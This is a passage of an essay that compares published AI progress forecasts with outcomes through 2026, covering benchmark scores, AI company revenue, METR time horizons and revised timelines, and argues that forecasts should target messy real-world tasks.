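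Sceptics can misuse gaps as well. If they decide after each success that the gap it closed never mattered, no evidence can count against their view. Demski accused Benson-Tilsen of something like this, warning that it is easy to pick out whatever AI hasn't done yet and call it fundamental.

### The forecasts so far

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that a forecaster would have done quite well by assuming that anything company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

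Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored their own scenario. The table combines results from both.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026, Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026, Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026, most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
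| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, survey of AI researchers | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), mid-2025, *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025, most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026, superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
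| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026, *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Some forecasts went out of date almost at once. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey in which people forecast FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model had already passed the median forecast of those who answered before it was announced.

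Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated how much progress a small rise in a low score can represent. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds of success, nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81) and far more than one from 10% to 12% (0.20).

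*AI 2027* was unusual in predicting somewhat faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. One of the measures behind schedule was how much AI was speeding up AI research. Nine months later, the group estimated that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario.

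The group's dates have also moved a good deal. Its December update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), pushed back its forecast for full automation of coding by three to five years. About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. These forecasters deserve credit for publishing their models and changing their minds openly, but the size of the changes shows how uncertain any single date is.

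### Changes of mind

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in early March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would require a doubling every 3.3 months. The new forecast may never be testable, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

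Cotra also explained how such a trend might lead to agents completing much larger projects. She suggested that most work that takes a person many months consists of tasks of a few weeks each. If agents could do 80-hour tasks consistently, some could manage the project while others did the individual tasks. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

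Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) explains why he roughly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He had expected agents' 50% time horizon to be about four times longer on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times longer.

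Greenblatt's explanation is that easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can train models on tasks that are easy to check, and an agent working on such a task can write its own tests and correct its mistakes until the tests pass. Tasks that developers can check during training, but that the agent can't easily check for itself, get only the first benefit. He thought that, for AI, these tasks were closer in difficulty to tasks that are hard for anyone to check than to the easy-to-check ones.

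His own trials fit this account. On two very large software projects, his agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that required good ideas for improving something already well optimised, they made a few days' to just over a week's progress. He thought judgement was improving substantially more slowly than general skill at agentic work, and that little of current AI research was of the easy kind.

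Greenblatt's new forecast is therefore partly an inference from an easy end to the middle, as he acknowledges. He reasons that the successes are evidence of greater general ability and may speed up research, and that progress has been faster than he expected. Raising his forecast from 15% to just under 30% seems a sensible response to this evidence, though raising it to 90% would be hard to justify.

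*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticised people for reading too much into METR's trend. The trend had few data points, and by METR's own extrapolation AI wouldn't reach a one-month time horizon until between late 2028 and early 2031. In 2026 its author added a note at the top saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

The note doesn't give a reason, but in 2025 the author had told a commenter what evidence would be persuasive. Novel insights from models would count most, but it would also matter if METR's results held up and if Claude got better at the video game Pokémon. Since then, models have solved open mathematical problems, METR's trend has become steeper, and Claude has finished two Pokémon games.

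### Which surprises came from the middle?

The largest surprises in the table were in mathematics and competitive programming, which are easy ends for language models. They show that forecasters underestimated how fast models would improve there, but they don't show how quickly the middle of the distribution would follow. The surprises also aren't independent, since one improvement in training can raise scores on several benchmarks and make several forecasts wrong.

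Revenue is different, because much of it comes from people using AI in their ordinary work. If models were good only at contests, companies would hardly pay $100 billion a year for them, so revenue is evidence against the view that progress stops at the ends. But customers also pay for help with tasks that they check and finish themselves, so revenue doesn't show how much of the middle AI can do alone. AI revenue is also only about a tenth of one percent of the world's economic output, which fits another forecast that most people got right, that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

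*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, gives a more direct comparison. In January, Cotra had chosen an easier and a harder milestone in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of reaching the easier one in 2026 and a 20% chance of reaching the harder one. By mid-August, AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in video. In mathematics, AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and she thought they had met, at least in spirit, the harder milestone of a paper fit for a top journal.

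Event planning was the area closest to everyday work. For the easier milestone, an agent had to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including invitations, food and a budget. Cotra thought models could already do each part of the task, but she could find no clear case of an agent doing all of it. The harder milestone, a wedding with 100 guests, was "very clearly far from" met. She expected agents' poor reliability and judgement to cause serious trouble in a project that size.

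That is consistent with her forecast for planning, since she had given the wedding only a 20% chance. But across all ten milestones, she judged progress to be 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She acknowledged that she had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Forecasts about whole jobs have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions and had settled five by September. The one that came true was a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The four misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish a general rule, but they show that some recent AI forecasts have been too early.

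Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in Kokotajlo's forecasts, which were mostly right about technology and mostly wrong about politics and culture. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories under central control by mid-2026, but they still compete independently.

The driving forecasts were mostly about the middle. Musk and Urmson predicted cars that would drive the public around without supervision, which requires very high reliability. Many of the recent forecasts that proved too slow were about tests, where a wrong answer does no harm, or about tools whose users can correct mistakes. The choice of forecaster also matters, because Musk and Urmson ran driverless car projects, and company leaders were the group Todd found too optimistic about AI.

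However, AI has not always reached the middle of the task distribution later than forecast. AI revenue, the share of work done with AI help and the acceleration of AI research all exceeded most forecasts, and people stay involved in all three. Forecasts that AI would replace people in whole jobs have more often been too early, as they were for driving.

### Forecasting the middle directly

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Rob Wiblin lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general intelligence. Forecasters can make that question easier to answer by naming specific tasks from the middle of the distribution in advance, as Cotra did with the wedding. It helps if someone else chooses the tasks or draws them at random from real work, because forecasters tend to choose tasks that are easy to describe.

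Each task then needs its own forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project took a step in this direction by starting to use revenue and measures of how much AI speeds up work alongside METR's coding time horizons. Combining separate forecasts requires considering whether they depend on the same advances. Suppose a job has five gaps, each with an 80% chance of closing by 2028. The chance that all five will have closed by then is only 33% if they close independently, but 80% if a single advance would close them all.

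The forecaster should also say beforehand what would count as closing a gap. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. People could argue for years about whether that had happened, so Greenblatt turned the prediction into more specific claims in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, where he also explained why he was sceptical.

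For the museum that is losing families, a forecast might be that by the end of 2027, an agent given only the director's question and access to the staff and records will write a report at least as good as a paid consultant's in 20 of 40 museums. Nobody may help the agent, and independent experts will judge the reports without knowing who wrote each one.

Somebody also has to run the test. Cotra asked two models whether an agent had already organised a birthday party like the one she described. She got one answer that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and another that it probably hadn't. Putting the agent in charge of twenty real parties would have settled the question.
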